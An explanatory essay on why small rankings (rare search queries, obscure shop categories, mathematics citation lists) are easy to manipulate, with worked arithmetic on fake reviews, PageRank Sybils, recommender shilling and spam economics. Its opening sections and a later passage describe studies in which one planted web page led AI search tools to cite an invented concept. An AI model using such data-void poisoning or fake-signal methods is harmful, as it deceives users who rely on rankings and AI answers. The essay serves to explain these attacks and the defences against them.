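# Why thin niches and obscure rankings are the first to be manipulated by automation

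## What is a thin niche, and how can its ranking be manipulated?

A thin niche is a category, search query, topic or language with few genuine items and few genuine votes, readers or moderators. Examples include beekeeping software in an app store and a Wikipedia edition with a handful of active editors. Search engines, stores and charts rank items by signs of public interest, so where there is little genuine interest, a small amount of automated content or fake activity can determine the ranking.

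Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* with a political statistic they made up. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) Their "Mandate Skew Index" purported to measure the gap between vote share and governing power. They put one page about it on a website that was more than six years old and waited 25 days. They then asked about the index in three AI search tools, which are chatbots that look up web pages and write an answer from them, using a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone in each. Seven of the nine answers cited the page. This was one of their better results. Across 56 invented topics, the planted page or its contents turned up in 31% of answers.

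### How a ranking turns signals into an order

A ranking system converts evidence about each item into a score and sorts the items by score. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum, so an item with s₁ sales and s₂ good reviews scores w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how much the operator trusts each kind of evidence. Real systems are much more complicated, and their operators keep the details private, but an item's rank still depends on how its score compares with the others. Forty sales a month might put a book first in a category where the runner-up sells 35, but hundreds of places down in a category where hundreds of titles sell 4,000.

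A ranking's signals are the things it counts, and they differ from one ranking to another. Search engines count links, among many other things. In 2004 a company called DarkBlue announced a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web, "nigritude ultramarine", and offered prizes to whoever could get a page to the top of Google for it. According to Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), consultants in search engine optimisation (SEO, shaping pages so that search engines rank them higher) tried every trick they had, but lost to a blogger, Anil Dash, who wrote one post and asked his readers to link to it. Google treats a link somewhat like a vote, and Dash had both the links and a blog with an established reputation.

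Google also learns from what people do with its results. A US court ruling on remedies in the government's antitrust case against Google, excerpted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, describes a component called Navboost. Google trains it on 13 months of users' queries and clicks, an amount of data that would take Bing over 17 years to receive. A query that nobody has typed before has no such history. Google can use data from similar queries, which is partly why it uses language models, but otherwise it has to order the pages by their words, the links to them and how recent they are, all of which a page's owner can influence.

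Shop rankings based on purchases and reviews can reinforce themselves. In the late 1990s, Amazon's software detected that people who bought Jon Krakauer's mountaineering book *Into Thin Air* also liked *Touching the Void*, an older book by Joe Simpson that was nearly out of print. It began recommending Simpson's book to Krakauer's buyers. Those buyers bought it and wrote glowing reviews, which led to more recommendations, and by 2004 it was outselling *Into Thin Air* by more than two to one. These purchases were genuine, but fake ones can start the same loop, and in a category with few sales a small number is enough.

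Music and app charts count plays, sales or downloads, usually over a recent window, so a short burst can beat years of steady popularity. A wiki ranks almost nothing internally, and an edit stands until somebody changes it. Outsiders see only a crude measure of a wiki's size, such as the article counts Wikipedia's front page uses to group its language editions. An AI search tool retrieves some pages and condenses them into one answer, so the pages that do well in retrieval can determine everything the user reads.

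### The long tail

Manipulation of thin niches matters more if many people visit them in total. The argument that they do goes back to *The Long Tail*, a 2004 Wired article by Chris Anderson that popularized the phrase. It refers to the very large number of items that each attract a few people, as opposed to the "head", the small number that nearly everybody wants. Anderson wrote that a record shop had to sell at least two copies of a CD a year to cover the rent on half an inch of shelf, whereas an online service has no shelf space to pay for. The streaming service Rhapsody offered 735,000 tracks at the time, and listeners played each of the 400,000 most popular at least once a month. The tracks outside the top 10,000 drew more plays in total than the top 10,000 did.

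Anderson noticed that the tail contains a lot of rubbish, but he wasn't worried about it. Online, he wrote, "it just sits harmlessly on some server", because recommendation software wouldn't steer anyone towards it. That was reasonable to believe of software that learns from genuine purchases, but it fails once somebody can generate purchases to influence the recommendations.

Search queries also have a long tail, though estimates of its length depend on who is measuring. In the best-known estimate, Google says that 15% of the searches it sees each day are new to it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) found that Google gave the figure as 25% in 2007, 15% in 2013, and 15% every time since. Google's John Mueller repeated it after AI search arrived, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. Google also says it handles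 more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year*, which would mean roughly 2 billion new queries a day.

Google's figure calls for a little caution because it is a round number that hasn't changed in a decade and only Google can check it. A newly worded search also isn't necessarily about a new subject. A misspelled or wordy version of a common question presumably counts as new, and Google will have plenty of decent pages to show for it.

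Testimony in the antitrust case supports this. The plaintiffs' filing, *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, quotes a Google engineer who called long-tail queries extremely rare individually but collectively "a significant part of the query stream". It also reports an economist's comparison of Google and Bing, in which about half of all queries issued were phrases that only Google saw. The plaintiffs had reason to emphasize rare queries, since they wanted to show that Google's size gives it an advantage on them, but the engineer worked for Google.

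The most detailed breakdown comes from companies that sell to marketers, and it suggests that the long tail is small. SparkToro, an audience-research firm, studied nearly 332 million Google searches using data from Datos, which the SEO software company Semrush owns. Just 148 terms made up 15% of the searches, and the long tail made up 3.6%. Search Engine Land, which reported the findings in *Surprising data* (2024), also belongs to Semrush and disclosed the connection.

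That 3.6% is nearly an artefact of the cutoff used. MediaPost's *Even With AI, Only 148 Terms Drive 15% Of Google Searches* (2024) explains that the 148-term calculation covered only queries with at least 100 searches over 21 months. That cutoff removes most of the tail. The article also reports that the researchers looked at everything their panel of 130,000 devices typed in September 2024, and that 59% of the 1.05 million distinct terms occurred exactly once. This figure overstates the tail, since a query that one panel member typed once may be quite common in the world at large.

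A few terms can account for a large share of searches even though most distinct terms are rare. For manipulation, the number of distinct terms matters at least as much as search volume, because each query produces its own ranking. Many people compete for the few valuable rankings in the head, while the tail contains an enormous number of rankings, most of which nobody has ever tried to win.

### What counts as manipulation

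Manipulation means adding content or signals to win a position that genuine interest would not give. Some of it uses fake signals, such as bought reviews, bots that play a song all night, or networks of Sybils, which are fake accounts or pages made to look independent. The item being promoted may still be real.

Mass-produced content manipulates rankings by changing what there is to rank. Somebody generates thousands of pages, books or tracks and lets them spread over thousands of small rankings, often without a single fake vote. Google has called this "scaled content abuse" in its spam policies since a March 2024 update, which is cited in *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-generated commercial web pages.

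*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division between those who might try to influence AI search. A minimal publisher registers ordinary accounts and posts by hand, while a commercial operator adds coordinated posting and synthetic engagement. The experiments used only the minimal approach, yet within seven days 8 of 10 AI search platforms cited a concept the researchers had invented. Content alone can be enough when nobody else has written about a subject, and fake votes become useful mainly when there is competing content.

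Well-meant automation is harder to classify. A volunteer who machine-translates thousands of articles to help a small-language wiki grow is not trying to win anything, so is not a manipulator by the definition above. Readers who can't tell which sentences a competent speaker wrote are no better off for the volunteer's good intentions. Intent does matter for the remedy, because a site can ban a spammer, but a volunteer may only need someone to explain the problem.

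Real and fake signals can be hard to tell apart. The links that won the 2004 contest came from real people who liked Dash, but they linked as a favour to him, to help him rank for a meaningless phrase. Bloggers thought he had won on his good reputation, while the consultants complained that he had relied on his popularity without doing the work.

### Three ways to fall first

People who say that thin niches are manipulated first may mean that small rankings take fewer fake reviews, pages or dollars to capture. Testing that would require comparing how much it takes to reach the same position in a small category and in a large one. They may instead mean that manipulators get to small rankings earlier, which would require evidence of when manipulation began in each. Or they may mean that manipulators capture small rankings more completely, which would require measuring what share of the results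 a visitor sees is junk.

A ranking can be very easy to capture and remain untouched for years because nobody gains anything by capturing it. Spammers may well reach a lucrative category earlier but never take over more than a small part of it. Suppose 30 junk books are added to a category of 10 genuine ones, and 10,000 are added to a category of 100,000. The large category receives over three hundred times as much junk, but junk makes up only about 9% of it, compared with three quarters of the small category. Visitors to the small category therefore have a much harder time finding a genuine book.

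The Mandate Skew Index provides only limited evidence about the effort needed to capture a topic. Guerra and colleagues showed that an empty topic takes little effort to capture, but they did not test crowded topics for comparison. They explain that success varied so much between invented topics that comparing them with busier ones would have confused the effect of the subject with the effect of crowding.

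Timing also matters, because early positions can last. Dash's post was still Google's top result for its phrase fifteen years later. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes how one joke page on his own site led ChatGPT and Google to name him, within a day, as the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism. A rival then published her own page but did not displace him. Germain guesses that coverage of his stunt, including his own article debunking it, had by then given his claim more weight.

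### Four conditions

Four conditions could make a small ranking easy to take over, and they don't always occur together. One is that there may be few signals to outweigh. If the leader of a category has 35 sales, a challenger needs only 36. Another is that the cost per niche may be low, and automation has greatly reduced it. Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on their study of 56 topics, or about $19 per topic, presumably without counting their own time. At such prices, a manipulator can afford to try many niches and see which are profitable.

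There may also be little competing content, since a search engine can only rank the pages that exist and some queries have hardly any. Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* examines how manipulators exploit such queries, which Golebiewski named data voids. Scarcity makes a ranking easy to win only while no one else is competing for it. Nobody had written about nigritude ultramarine before the contest, yet within days it was one of the most contested queries on the web, and a throwaway page would not have ranked well.

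The remaining condition is that few people are watching. Popular pages have readers who complain, competitors who report cheating, and moderators with some reason to look at them. Anderson urged film companies to issue their archives, and every film accepted at the Sundance festival, on cheap DVDs, on the grounds that in a long-tail economy "it's more expensive to evaluate than to release". The same imbalance works against moderators, because checking a new listing takes as long in a category with three buyers a month as in one with three million.

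## How many fake signals does it take to climb a small ranking?

For some ranking signals, school algebra is enough to work out how many fakes a manipulator needs.

### Star ratings

Suppose an item has n reviews with an average of m stars out of five, and its seller wants an average of t. Adding k fake five-star reviews brings the total to nm + 5k stars from n + k reviews. The new average is (nm + 5k)/(n + k), and setting that equal to t and rearranging gives

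k = n(t − m)/(5 − t)

For a rise from 4.0 to 4.5 stars, the fraction (t − m)/(5 − t) equals one, so the seller needs as many fake reviews as there are genuine ones. That means 10 fakes for an item with 10 reviews and 10,000 for an item with 10,000. Raising the average to 4.8 takes four fakes for every genuine review, and no number of fakes can raise it to 5.

Fake bad reviews of a competitor have a larger effect. By the same reasoning, lowering the average of n reviews from m to t takes n(m − t)/(t − 1) one-star reviews. A seller with 12 reviews averaging 4.0 would need 12 fakes to reach 4.5, but only two to lower a rival with 12 reviews from 4.5 to 4.0. This is most useful in a category with one or two serious rivals, because lowering the ratings of two rivals among hundreds changes very little.

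In these formulas, n is the number of reviews the site counts, which may be smaller than the number it displays. If a site counts only the past month's reviews, even a famous product has a modest n. Some sites also pull the averages of items with few reviews towards an overall average, so that a handful of perfect scores doesn't put an unknown product first.

### Links

PageRank, the formula on which Google's founders built their search engine, scores a page by the links pointing to it. It describes an imaginary web user who, at each step, follows a random link on the current page with probability d, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from all N pages on the web. A page's score is the share of steps this user spends on it:

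PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q.

A page that nobody links to scores (1 − d)/N, which is its share of the random jumps. Call this the baseline. Now suppose a manipulator creates a fake page with no incoming links and one outgoing link, to the target. The fake page has the baseline score and passes on a fraction d of it, so it adds d(1 − d)/N to the target's score. With d at 0.85, each fake page is worth 85% of a baseline. (Each one also increases N slightly, but that makes no noticeable difference on a web of billions of pages.)

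Ten fakes therefore add 8.5 baselines. This raises a page that nobody had linked to from 1 baseline to 9.5, but it raises a page with 100,000 baselines by less than 0.01%.

N is the size of the whole web, so the baseline is the same in a thin niche as in a crowded one, but the scores of the pages already there differ. To overtake a page whose score is s times the baseline, a newcomer needs more than (s − 1)/0.85 fakes. If the best page on a topic scores 5 times the baseline, that takes 5 fakes, and if it scores 100,000 times the baseline, about 118,000.

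In *Manipulability of PageRank under Sybil Strategies* (2006), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman calculated how much a page can gain from the best arrangement of fake pages. The target links only to its fakes and they link straight back, so the imaginary user keeps returning. This multiplies the target's score by up to 1/(1 − d²), or about 3.6, on top of what the fakes contribute themselves. With ten fakes, the page that started at the baseline score ends up with about 34 times that score.

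The 3.6-fold gain is proportional, so a famous page could get it as well as a small one. But the famous page would have to drop all its links to the rest of the web, and search engines can easily detect a closed loop of that kind. The gain from adding fakes, by contrast, favours pages at the bottom of the ranking.

Cheng and Friedman had earlier proved, more generally, that Sybils can exploit any reputation system that depends only on the pattern of links and ignores which page is which. Basic PageRank is such a system. Its random jumps give every new page a little score, so anyone can generate score by creating pages. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) describes a variant, personalized PageRank, in which the jumps land only on trusted pages. A new fake page then starts with no score to pass on, but the ranking favours pages near the trusted ones, and covering the whole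 web might require a great many trusted pages.

How far fake signals move a ranking also depends on its formula. *Leaders in Social Networks, the Delicious Case* (2011) reports a simulation in which users of Delicious, a bookmarking site, gave themselves fake followers. Their positions moved much less under an alternative called LeaderRank than under PageRank. Google uses many signals besides links, so these calculations can't predict a page's real position there.

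### Recommendations from similar users

Many recommendation systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from other people's ratings. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested how easily fake users could distort such a system. They used nearly a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 people on MovieLens, a film site that their research group runs. They chose 22 films to promote, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users who gave those films top marks. The fake users also rated every other film, mostly close to its average, to resemble as many real people as possible.

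The researchers counted how many of the 22 promoted films appeared in each person's top 40 recommendations, since the median MovieLens user stopped browsing within the first 40. Before the attack, the average was 0.57 films. With 25 fake users, a third of one percent of the membership, it rose to about 8. With 100, it rose to between 11 and 12, more than half of the promoted films.

These results are for an algorithm called user-user, which finds the people whose tastes most resemble yours and averages their opinions. Films with few ratings were much easier to promote. Across the 22 films, a curve fitted to the number of ratings accounted for 87% of the variation in how much more often each film appeared in people's top 40s.

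This is probably because the algorithm predicts your rating of a film from the ratings of the 20 people most like you who have rated it. If only eight real people have rated the film, plausible fakes will fill at least 12 of the 20 places. If 2,000 real people have rated it, a fake has to resemble you more closely than hundreds of them do to be included. Lam and Riedl also tested whether using 500 people would help, but it made the algorithm slightly easier to manipulate overall. That makes sense for obscure films, since 500 places leave room for every fake.

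The other algorithm in the study, item-item, was much harder to manipulate. It finds films similar to the one in question and averages your ratings of them, so a fake user can change which films seem similar but not your ratings. Even after the most effective attack, the average person's top 40 included fewer than one of the 22 films, and a film's obscurity made no clear difference. Whether having few ratings makes a film easier to manipulate therefore depends on how the system uses those ratings.

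This is an old experiment on one film site, and newer recommenders work differently. The attack was also crude, and Lam and Riedl point out that an operator could catch their fake accounts by looking for ones that had rated an unreasonable number of films. Their experiment was partly inspired by a long-standing MovieLens user who was convinced that somebody was promoting new releases this way, but they searched the site's data and found no sign of it.

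### Why few sales also hide the fraud

A shop could look for fraud by watching for items that suddenly sell more than usual. This works badly for items that rarely sell. Suppose an item's genuine weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of random fluctuations, is √λ. A manipulator who doubles the item's sales adds λ fake purchases, and

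λ/√λ = √λ

so the doubled figure is √λ standard deviations above normal. For an item that sells 4 copies a week, that is 2 standard deviations. For one that sells 10,000 it is 100.

An item with no fake sales that averages 4 sales a week will sell 8 or more in about 5% of weeks by chance. A shop with 1,000 such items that investigated every doubling would have about 50 false alarms to check each week. The best seller's sales would essentially never double by chance.

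The largest figures overstate the advantage of size, because real demand isn't so steady. Holidays, television appearances and price cuts affect everything a shop sells. Suppose that demand also swings by about 30% from week to week for reasons unrelated to fraud, in addition to the Poisson fluctuations:

| Average weekly sales | A doubling, with steady demand | A doubling, with 30% swings in demand |
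|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 standard deviations | 1.7 standard deviations |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.3 |

With these swings, a doubling stands out about twice as clearly for the best seller as for the item with 4 weekly sales, instead of fifty times as clearly. Almost all of that difference is between the smallest item and the other two, and beyond about 100 sales a week, extra volume barely makes a doubling easier to spot.

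An operator who watches only a recommender's average error might also miss fake ratings. In Lam and Riedl's experiment, none of the attacks increased that error by more than 0.023 stars.

Other clues, such as timing, don't depend on the weekly total. If an item averages 4 sales a week, at least 4 of them will fall within the same hour by coincidence only about once in 400,000 weeks. A burst like that is suspicious even in the smallest niche, though it might come from a teacher telling a class to buy a textbook. A manipulator can avoid such bursts by spreading purchases out.

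Accounts that repeatedly buy the same titles are another clue. Two strangers who each pick 30 titles at random from a catalogue of 100,000 will almost never have one in common. If 20 of their titles match, something connects them, even if none of those titles had unusual sales in any week. Su, Zeng and Chen studied coordinated promotion by groups of accounts in *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System*. A manipulator can defeat this check by using each account only once, but then has to pay for many more accounts.

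When the same accounts review several products, the overlap is harder to interpret in a thin niche, because the same few enthusiasts buy many of the same products. Forty accounts that all review the same beekeeping manuals may belong to a fraudster or to members of a beekeeping club. Citations in narrow scientific fields are similarly hard to interpret, since specialists naturally cite one another.

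### The mathematics list

Each year the data company Clarivate publishes a list of Highly Cited Researchers, based on its Web of Science database of academic papers. Researchers become candidates by writing enough "highly cited papers" over roughly a decade. Clarivate's *Citation Thresholds* defines these as the 1% of papers with the most citations in their field and year of publication.

Clarivate left mathematics out of its 2023 list of highly cited researchers. *Highly Cited Researchers 2023* (2023) explains that few people work on each mathematical topic and papers receive few citations on average, so small increases "tend to distort" the picture of the whole field. This made mathematics more vulnerable to people trying to manipulate citations for status or rewards.

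Podlubny (2024), in *Detection of the papermilling behavior*, reports that a mathematics paper published in 2025 needed only 3 citations to count as highly cited, which means being in the top 1%. A 2024 paper needed 9, a 2023 paper 19 and a 2015 paper 92. Self-citations count, so a group could push a new paper into the top 1% by citing it in three more of its own papers. The group could then raise those three papers the same way, by citing them in its next batch.

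Agricola, Heller, Schilders and colleagues (2025), in *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, examined the 2019 list for a working group of two international mathematical organizations. Of the 89 mathematicians on it, 11 gave their main affiliation as China Medical University in Taiwan, which has no mathematics programme, compared with three for Stanford. Only five of the 89 had won any of 29 major mathematics prizes. For the median listed researcher, about 13% of citations were self-citations, compared with 7% for the 1,000 most cited authors in a database that mathematicians curate and 0.2% for prizewinners.

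None of that proves that anyone cheated. More than a third of the listed researchers worked mainly on differential equations, and people in some areas of mathematics write and cite more than others. Prize committees also have their own preferences.

Safón, Docampo and Cram (2025), in *Screening articles by citation reputation*, tried to separate popularity from influence by weighting each citation by the prestige of the citing author's university multiplied by the score of the citing journal. A journal's score in turn depends on the weighted citations it receives, so they kept recalculating until the scores settled. This is similar to PageRank with trusted pages, where well-regarded universities are the source of trust.

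One study compared 150 highly cited mathematicians with 150 whom their peers had recognized through prizes, major grants or election to academies. When all 300 were ranked by weighted citations per paper, the top 100 included 93 from the peer-recognized group, and the bottom 100 were all from the highly cited group. The method partly produces this result, because prizewinners tend to work at prestigious universities and be cited by colleagues there. The researchers acknowledge that the method may be unfair to small and emerging groups, particularly in the global South.

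Safón and colleagues' other finding doesn't depend on prestige. Of the 150 highly cited mathematicians, 85 belonged to a single network of co-authors, whereas the largest network in the comparison group had seven members. They suggest this may be one reason for the concerns about cooperative manipulation. A network of that size could also result from an active research topic, so the purpose of the citations matters.

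*The Signal and the Noise* (Docampo, 2026) describes a review article on using polymer membranes to absorb carbon dioxide that cites one mathematician's work 35 times and another's 20 times, including to support a statement that large membranes are difficult and costly to make. The two mathematicians' highly cited papers are all in functional analysis, a branch of pure mathematics, and deal with subjects such as inequalities for elliptic integrals. Nobody who had honestly read the sources would cite them this way. The citations came from chemistry, where papers have long reference lists, so the fake signals in a small field can come from a much larger one.

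Docampo also divides the number of citations a researcher receives by the number of papers citing them. For 80% of mathematicians with more than 20 papers over a decade, this ratio is between 1.1 and 1.6. Among the suspicious cases he lists, one author at Huzhou University in China had about 12,000 citations from 3,600 papers, a ratio above 3, and another case had a ratio above 5.

Timing is also evidence, because mathematical results usually take years to attract citations, so an honest researcher's citations should lag behind their papers. Podlubny compared two mathematicians who had both been on Clarivate's list. For one, citations kept rising after the number of new papers had begun to fall. The other published about four papers a year until 2011, then up to 45 a year, and citations rose in step with no delay. Of the 82 researchers from the 2019 list whom Podlubny could identify, 68%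 had both a strong correlation between yearly papers and yearly citations and a low ratio of influential papers to total papers. He devised that ratio himself, and it would also penalize an honest but very prolific author, so it is better for choosing whom to investigate than for proving misconduct.

The manipulation changed which institutions ranked highest in mathematics. According to Docampo, China Medical University had no papers in the top 1% of mathematics in 2000–2004 or 2010–2014. In 2020–2024 it had 124, more than any other institution, while Stanford had 35. The manipulation also affected the much busier Academic Ranking of World Universities, which counts highly cited researchers and gives a mathematician as much weight as a biologist. Agricola and colleagues report that China Medical University was in that ranking's top 300 in 2022 and fell to the top 500 in 2024, which they attribute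 to the removal of mathematics from Clarivate's list.

Other fields have similar problems. *Gaming the Metrics?* (2025) examined a group of universities whose output of highly cited articles surged across the sciences, and found that they cited one another heavily. King Khalid University in Saudi Arabia went from 26 such articles to 878, a far greater increase than in its total output. Agricola and colleagues argue that fraudulent publishing occurs in every field and may well be more common in the life sciences. Mathematics stands out because a modest number of citations could determine so much of its list.

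Clarivate left mathematics out of its Highly Cited Researchers list in 2024 and restored it in 2025 with 65 names. David Pendlebury, who leads its research analysis, told Retraction Watch (*Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers*, 2025) that the company had seen "the dominance of a particular topic taking over all of mathematics". Clarivate consulted Docampo, whose algorithm's results agreed with its choices. It had also tightened its checks in every field. It excluded 500 candidates in 2022, more than 1,000 in 2023 and 2,400 in 2025, including 432 in 2025 who had published implausibly many papers. Since at least 2023 it has considered a researcher's influence narrow if more than half of their citations come from co-authors.

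According to Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), which accompanies the list published on 18 November, its analysts now screen highly cited mathematics papers before the analysis begins, to remove those that would distort it. Clarivate doesn't publish its cutoffs because doing so might help people game them. Without them, outsiders can't easily judge how well the screening works.

Podlubny's *Clarivate returned Mathematics to the list of Highly Cited Researchers (HCR), but…* reports that 17 of the 65 people on the 2025 mathematics list had not confirmed that their Web of Science profiles were theirs, and that Clarivate had initially linked one name to a materials scientist who shared it. Nine of the 65 were the main developers of a single software library, deal.II, who had written a series of papers together, nearly all announcing new versions. People who use the software presumably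 cite those papers in good faith, but one team's release announcements still accounted for 14% of the list.

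## Why would anyone attack a niche worth only a few dollars?

Small rankings take few fake signals to climb, but they also pay very little. Getting one page to the top of a query worth $4 a year doesn't justify an afternoon of someone's work. A program that makes a page for that query and for a hundred thousand others may still be profitable, because each extra page only has to earn more than it costs.

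### The break-even rule

Number the niches by how much money the top position would bring in, starting with the most valuable. Let v_i be the value of capturing niche i, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. Let c be the marginal cost, which is the cost of attempting one more niche once the manipulator has the software and accounts. An attempt earns p·v_i on average, so niche i is worth attacking if

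p·v_i > c

Suppose the second niche is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, so that v_i = v_1/i. Many kinds of popularity roughly follow this pattern, which statisticians call Zipf's law. The rule then becomes p·v_1/i > c, which holds for every i below p·v_1/c. The number of profitable niches is therefore

n = p·v_1/c

Suppose the top niche is worth $100,000, the nth niche is worth 1/n as much, and each page has a 50% chance of success. If a page costs $50, perhaps because a person has to write it, an attacker can expect to at least break even on 1,000 niches, the smallest worth $100. If a page costs 5 cents, that rises to a million niches, the smallest worth 10 cents.

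The manipulator spends $50,000 in both cases, since n·c always equals p·v_1. Income rises from about $374,000 to $720,000, so profit roughly doubles, from $324,000 to $670,000, while the number of rankings with a junk page competing in them grows a thousandfold. The extra 999,000 niches bring in about 35 cents each on average.

The same rule applies to honest publishers, but their costs are higher. With the same chance of success, someone who spends $500 researching and writing a good page can cover the cost in only 100 niches. Hobbyists and volunteers will write about some of the others for free, but in most of them the manipulator has no commercial competitor.

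### Relaxing the assumptions

The least realistic assumption is that the chance of success is the same everywhere. A 5-cent page about car insurance is very unlikely to outrank the large companies already there. Suppose instead that the chance in niche i is 0.5 × i²/(i² + 10,000). This formula is invented, but it sensibly gives a cheap page almost no chance in the biggest niches and nearly 50% in the small ones.

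| Niche | Value | Chance of capture | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $100,000 | 0.005% | $5 |
| 10th | $10,000 | 0.5% | $50 |
| 100th | $1,000 | 25% | $250 |
| 1,000th | $100 | 49.5% | $50 |
| 10,000th | $10 | 50% | $5 |
| 1,000,000th | $0.10 | 50% | $0.05 |

No niche is profitable while a page costs more than $250. As the cost falls, niches around the 100th most valuable become profitable first. At $50 a page, the 11th to the 989th are profitable, and at 5 cents nearly a million are. Under the simpler rule, the most valuable niche would have become profitable first and the thinnest last. If competition for the most valuable niches is fierce enough, manipulators should start in the middle and spread in both directions, but they should still reach the thinnest niches last.

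Competition in the most popular niches also makes thin niches more important to the manipulator. When the calculation includes this competition, cutting the cost of a page from $50 to 5 cents raises profit about sixfold, from $66,000 to $411,000.

The value of niches may also fall faster than Zipf's law implies. If it fell with the square of the rank, the 100th niche would be worth $10 instead of $1,000. With the original 50% chance everywhere, a page costing $50 would then pay in 31 niches and a page costing 5 cents in about 1,000, but the extra niches together would bring in only about $1,500, so few people would bother. The gain from spamming Google's long tail therefore depends on how much of Google's traffic lies there, which is disputed.

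Platforms can raise c as well. In the original example, a fee of $1 a page would cut the number of niches where a 5-cent page is profitable from a million to under 48,000, but the number where a $50 page is profitable only from 1,000 to 980. Deleting junk sooner has a similar effect. If v_i is a year's income and the platform removes each page after seven weeks, the manipulator collects about 13.5% of it, and the number of profitable niches falls from a million to about 135,000.

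### Scalable and targeted attacks

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used similar reasoning to explain why only a small fraction of internet users seemed to become victims of online crime each year, even though close to two billion people were online in 2010 and many neglected basic security. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, such as mass email, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Threatpost's report on his talk, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, explains that a criminal with the infrastructure in place pays almost nothing extra to send 10 million phishing emails instead of 5 million.

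A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so needs richer victims. According to Herley, this works only if wealth is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can see who they are. When niches follow Zipf's law, their value is also concentrated in a few. In the example with a million niches, the average niche is worth $1.44, and only about 7% are worth more than that. A person who works on one niche at a time will ignore nearly all of the rest.

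Herley's later work emphasizes that attackers have costs and must profit on average, so many technically possible attacks never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This might open an occasional account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Thin niches used to have some of the same protection. Writing a plausible review of beekeeping software meant spending an hour or so learning about the subject, and the niche earned too little to justify the time. Spammers could fill in templates by the thousand, but the pages were dreadful. A language model can do a passable version of that hour's work for very little money, which turns a targeted attack into a scalable one. Herley's argument is reassuring only while the work required for each target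 remains expensive.

The analogy isn't perfect, because each recipient of a phishing email sees only one email, while a ranking's operator sees the whole pattern. A search engine that finds 10,000 similar pages on one site has good reason to distrust them all. Scale makes each page cheaper to produce but leaves more evidence. A manipulator can hide some of that evidence by spreading the activity out, as in streaming fraud, where bots spread their plays across thousands of songs.

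### Search spam before language models

*Characterizing Long-tail SEO Spam on Cloud Web Hosting Services* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) provides some of the best evidence of how much a thin niche earned for a spammer when software could only fill in templates. The researchers looked for doorway pages, which attract visitors from a search engine and pass them on to another site, usually for a commission. Spammers had begun putting these pages on cloud hosting services, which were cheap or free and which search engines could not block entirely without blocking many legitimate users.

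The researchers searched Google for 1,500 terms that were either popular or typical of spam, keeping only results from ten hosting services. They gathered the other pages in the same directories, which gave them more than a million web addresses. They then trained a classifier on 200 hand-labelled directories, half of them spam. The classifier, which was right 92% of the time in testing, identified 3,186 spam directories containing 318,470 doorway pages.

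Most of the doorway pages targeted long, specific phrases. One product could have many such phrases, including "green coffee bean capsules australia" and the same phrase for the UK. Liao and colleagues extracted 236,368 phrases from the pages and tracked Google's results for them from October 2014 to October 2015. On average, 6% of the pages appeared in the top 10 results for a phrase they targeted, and 32% in the top 100.

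Longer phrases were easier to rank for. Doorway pages ranked first for phrases averaging about eight words and tenth for phrases averaging about six. The researchers attribute this to greater competition for short phrases. They also found that phrases in languages other than English were easier, and one doorway page was Google's first result for a Spanish phrase about painting in oils.

These figures describe phrases that spammers had chosen, so they don't show how much of the long tail was polluted, but they do give a rough idea of p. If 6% is a fair estimate, rather than the 50% in the worked example, a 5-cent page would pay in 120,000 niches instead of a million. That is still a lot of niches for crude pages, most of which just repeated their target phrase.

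To estimate earnings, the researchers followed one campaign of 384 pages that promoted a fake site for free e-books. Its links went through a service that published click counts, which showed about 1,500 clicks in October 2014. At 26.5 cents per click, a figure from earlier research on search spam, the campaign would have earned $396 that month. By January 2015 the estimate had reached $665.

That is about $1 per page in October. At that rate, a page that cost $50 to write would have taken four years to pay for itself, and the average doorway page lasted about seven weeks before the hosting service removed it. This campaign's pages lasted more than 40 weeks because its operator was good at hiding them, but even they would have lost money if a writer had been paid that much. They were made from templates on free hosting, so nearly all of the $396 may have been profit. The estimate relies on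 one campaign and an income per click taken from another source, so it is only rough.

An operator could earn more by making more pages. Liao and colleagues traced 225,008 of the doorway pages to 342 affiliate accounts, which receive the commissions, for an average of about 660 pages each. If every page had earned as much as those in the e-book campaign, an average account would have made nearly $700 a month, which was modest pay for a US professional but attractive in much of the world.

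The researchers suggested that search engines penalize pages that closely resemble one another, which would force spammers to spend more on distinct, better pages. This was sensible advice in 2016, but language models have since made distinct pages much cheaper to produce. They also suggested that hosting services make accounts more expensive to open, which raises the cost of spam however cheap the text becomes.

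### How fast the cost is falling

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering three quarters of the questions correctly on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

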